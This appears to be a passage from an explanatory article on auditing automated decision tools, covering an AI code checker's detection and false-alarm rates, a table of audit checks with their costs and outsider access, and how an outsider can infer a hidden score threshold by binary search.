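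|---|---|---|
| Notebooks, for one type of data leakage | People | 65% |
| 119 files from papers used to refine the tool | An AI model | 62% |
| The most serious warnings in those files | An AI model | 24% |
| 45 files from other papers | An AI model | 54% |

On the notebooks, the tool found every case of that type of leakage, but only 18 percent of a second type and none of a third. Someone has to read each warning, and about three-quarters of the most serious ones will be false alarms. Reading them may still be worthwhile, since 12 of the 17 papers in the last group had at least one error that the AI judge confirmed. But nobody outside the project has validated the tool. It also checks one file at a time, so it misses errors that span several files, and it isn't designed to check whether a threshold of 25 suits a particular hospital.

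The tool has its own settings, including the wording of its questions. Samsonau warns that small changes in that wording can substantially change the tool's findings, and that repeated runs may give different results.

### What the checks cost and who can do them

Some checks need the vendor's cooperation, while others need only a way to submit cases and see the results. The times for the language-model protocol and the code checker come from the studies, and the other figures are rough estimates.

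| Check | Main cost | Without access to the internals |
|---|---|---|
| List the values in force | Hours | Only for visible settings, though users can test whether a control works |
| Test known cases | Days or weeks to collect the cases | Yes, if the tester can submit them |
| Vary the settings | One run per combination | Only for settings that users can change |
| Use an independent method | Days or weeks of expert work | Yes, if the analyst has the data |
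| Fix settings in advance | About 10 days' wait for a new language model | Yes |
| Record each choice | Minutes per setting | The deployer can record its own choices but must ask the vendor about the rest |
| Approve and retest changes | A delay and a repeat of the tests | Outsiders can retest but can't block a change |
| Check the code automatically | 1 to 2.5 minutes per file, plus time to read the warnings | No |

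An outsider can sometimes work out a hidden threshold. A few decisions with known scores narrow it down, as they did for the loan applicant who learned that a score of 655 would have been enough. An outsider who can submit cases with any score she chooses needs at most seven to find a whole-number threshold between 0 and 100, because each case can halve the remaining range.
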